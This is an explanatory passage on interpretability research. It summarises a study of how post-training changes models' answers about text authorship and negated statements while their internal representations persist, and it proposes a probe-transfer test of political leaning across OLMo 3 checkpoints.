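A model's answers can change between checkpoints without a change in what the model represents. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined this in six base models and their post-trained versions, using questions with known answers. The models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI in one task, and judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" in the other.

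Laubrock fitted probes to the activations and compared them with the models' own log-odds for the two possible answers. These are approximate AUCs for the two models that Laubrock studied in most detail, converted from the paper's sensitivity scores:

| Task | Model | Probe | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | Above 95% | 47% | 36% |
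| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | Above 95% | 62% | 49% |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |

An AUC below 50% means the answers tend to rank the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers about authorship worse on average across the six model families, although results varied with the model, the texts and the prompt. It corrected the answers about negated statements wherever the base model had got them wrong. In both tasks, the activations contained much more information than the answers expressed.

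To find where the change occurs, Laubrock exchanged parts of the model between checkpoints in two ways. One, *stitching*, combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the Apertus base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model judged authorship about as well as the base model. The reverse combination did worse than either original model. The early layers therefore matter, but combining layers can itself cause problems, so stitching doesn't show exactly where the model computes the difference.

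*Patching* replaces a model's activations at chosen token positions with another model's. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's activations for the text barely changed its authorship judgements, but giving it those for the question that followed restored them. The reverse exchange made the base model fail. From the middle layers onward, the difference between the models therefore lay mainly at the question's token positions rather than the text's.

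A similar split appeared when probes fitted on one checkpoint were tested on the other. Probes fitted at the text positions worked almost as well on the other checkpoint, although many were so accurate that small losses would not have shown. Probes fitted at the last position before the answer transferred much less well in the upper layers.

The split isn't complete. In OLMo 2, replacing only the negated statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model represents the statement.

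Laubrock also showed that training data can set the direction of the change. Fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news raised its AUC on unseen news texts to nearly 100%. On chat messages, the same training lowered the AUC to about 34%, compared with 51% for training without the judgements. The model had learnt to rely on features that mark AI-written news, but in chats these features tend to indicate human authorship.

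### What carries over to politics

Two checkpoints can represent the same political leaning and still answer differently. If a base model gives left-wing answers and the assistant trained from it hedges, the leaning may still be present. Post-training that turns mixed answers into left-wing ones also doesn't necessarily create a new political representation.

But authorship and truth are properties of the text in the prompt, whereas a leaning is a property of the model. The closest political equivalent of Laubrock's tasks is judging whether a passage is left-wing. A probe for this could transfer perfectly between checkpoints and still measure only the slant of the text, as in hypothesis (c). There is also no correct answer on abortion that would show whether post-training had repaired or distorted the model's answer.

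The failure on chat messages has a political counterpart. Fine-tuning examples might teach a model to take the side that sounds more inclusive. That could be the left-wing side on discrimination but could be harder to predict on trade. Researchers should therefore test the effect of fine-tuning on each issue separately, including issues missing from the fine-tuning data.

### A test on OLMo 3

OLMo 3 suits the full comparison because its developers released the training data and the checkpoint after each stage. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have made that comparison for political leaning, although separate studies have used the methods it requires. Ceron and colleagues compared OLMo 3's answers with its training documents, Vo and colleagues tested answers across its checkpoints, and Laubrock transferred authorship probes between its base and final versions. Tam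 applied a political probe to a base model, but had fitted the probe only on the Instruct version of Llama.

The test could run as follows:

1. Give the base, supervised fine-tuning, preference-optimised and final checkpoints identical plain-text prompts on many issues. Use several openings, and repeat the later checkpoints with the chat template.
2. At each checkpoint, save activations at the end of the political statement and at the last token before the answer.
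3. Fit two probes per checkpoint. One learns the slant of left-wing and right-wing texts. The other learns which side that checkpoint takes on questions it answers openly.
4. Apply every probe to every other checkpoint, using issues left out of the fitting.
5. Calibrate the scores at each checkpoint with mirrored pairs of partisan replies, then compare them with forced choices and with the stance of the documents for that stage.

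The fourth step needs both directions. Let A(i→j) be the AUC of a probe fitted at checkpoint i and tested at checkpoint j. The average loss from transfer is

½ [A(i→i) − A(j→i) + A(j→j) − A(i→j)]

Suppose a probe fitted on the base model scores 90% on that model and 88% on the assistant, while one fitted on the assistant scores 92% on the assistant and 66% on the base model. The average loss is 14 percentage points, but nearly all of it comes from applying the assistant's probe to the base model. The base model's political direction still works in the assistant, but the assistant's probe relies on something that post-training added, perhaps the format of its replies. Someone who had fitted a probe only on the assistant could have wrongly concluded that the two models represent politics differently.

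Laubrock rescaled each checkpoint's activations by their own average before transferring a probe, so that a general shift between checkpoints wouldn't count as a change of direction. A political study should do the same when testing transfer, but not when measuring the leaning, because rescaling would also remove any overall shift to the left or right. The fifth step therefore calibrates with mirrored pairs instead.

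Eight issues are too few for the comparison with the documents, because a correlation of 0.66 then has a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Using 40 narrower issues, such as rent control and carbon taxes, would narrow that interval to about 0.44 to 0.81. The researcher should code left as positive throughout and check whether each checkpoint matches its own documents better than another model's.

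Even a close match would not establish the cause, so the last step should be to change the data. Ceron and colleagues classify only about 2.6% of the documents in the SFT mix as political. A researcher could fine-tune the base model on the full mix, on the mix without those documents, and on the mix without an equal number of random documents. If the leaning appears in the first and third models but not in the second, the political documents helped to produce it. This test works only if the first model reproduces the official checkpoint's leaning, and a smaller rerun may not. Laubrock reran OLMo 2's fine-tuning with 2% of the conversations and updated only a small set of added weights. This did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgements that the official training had caused.
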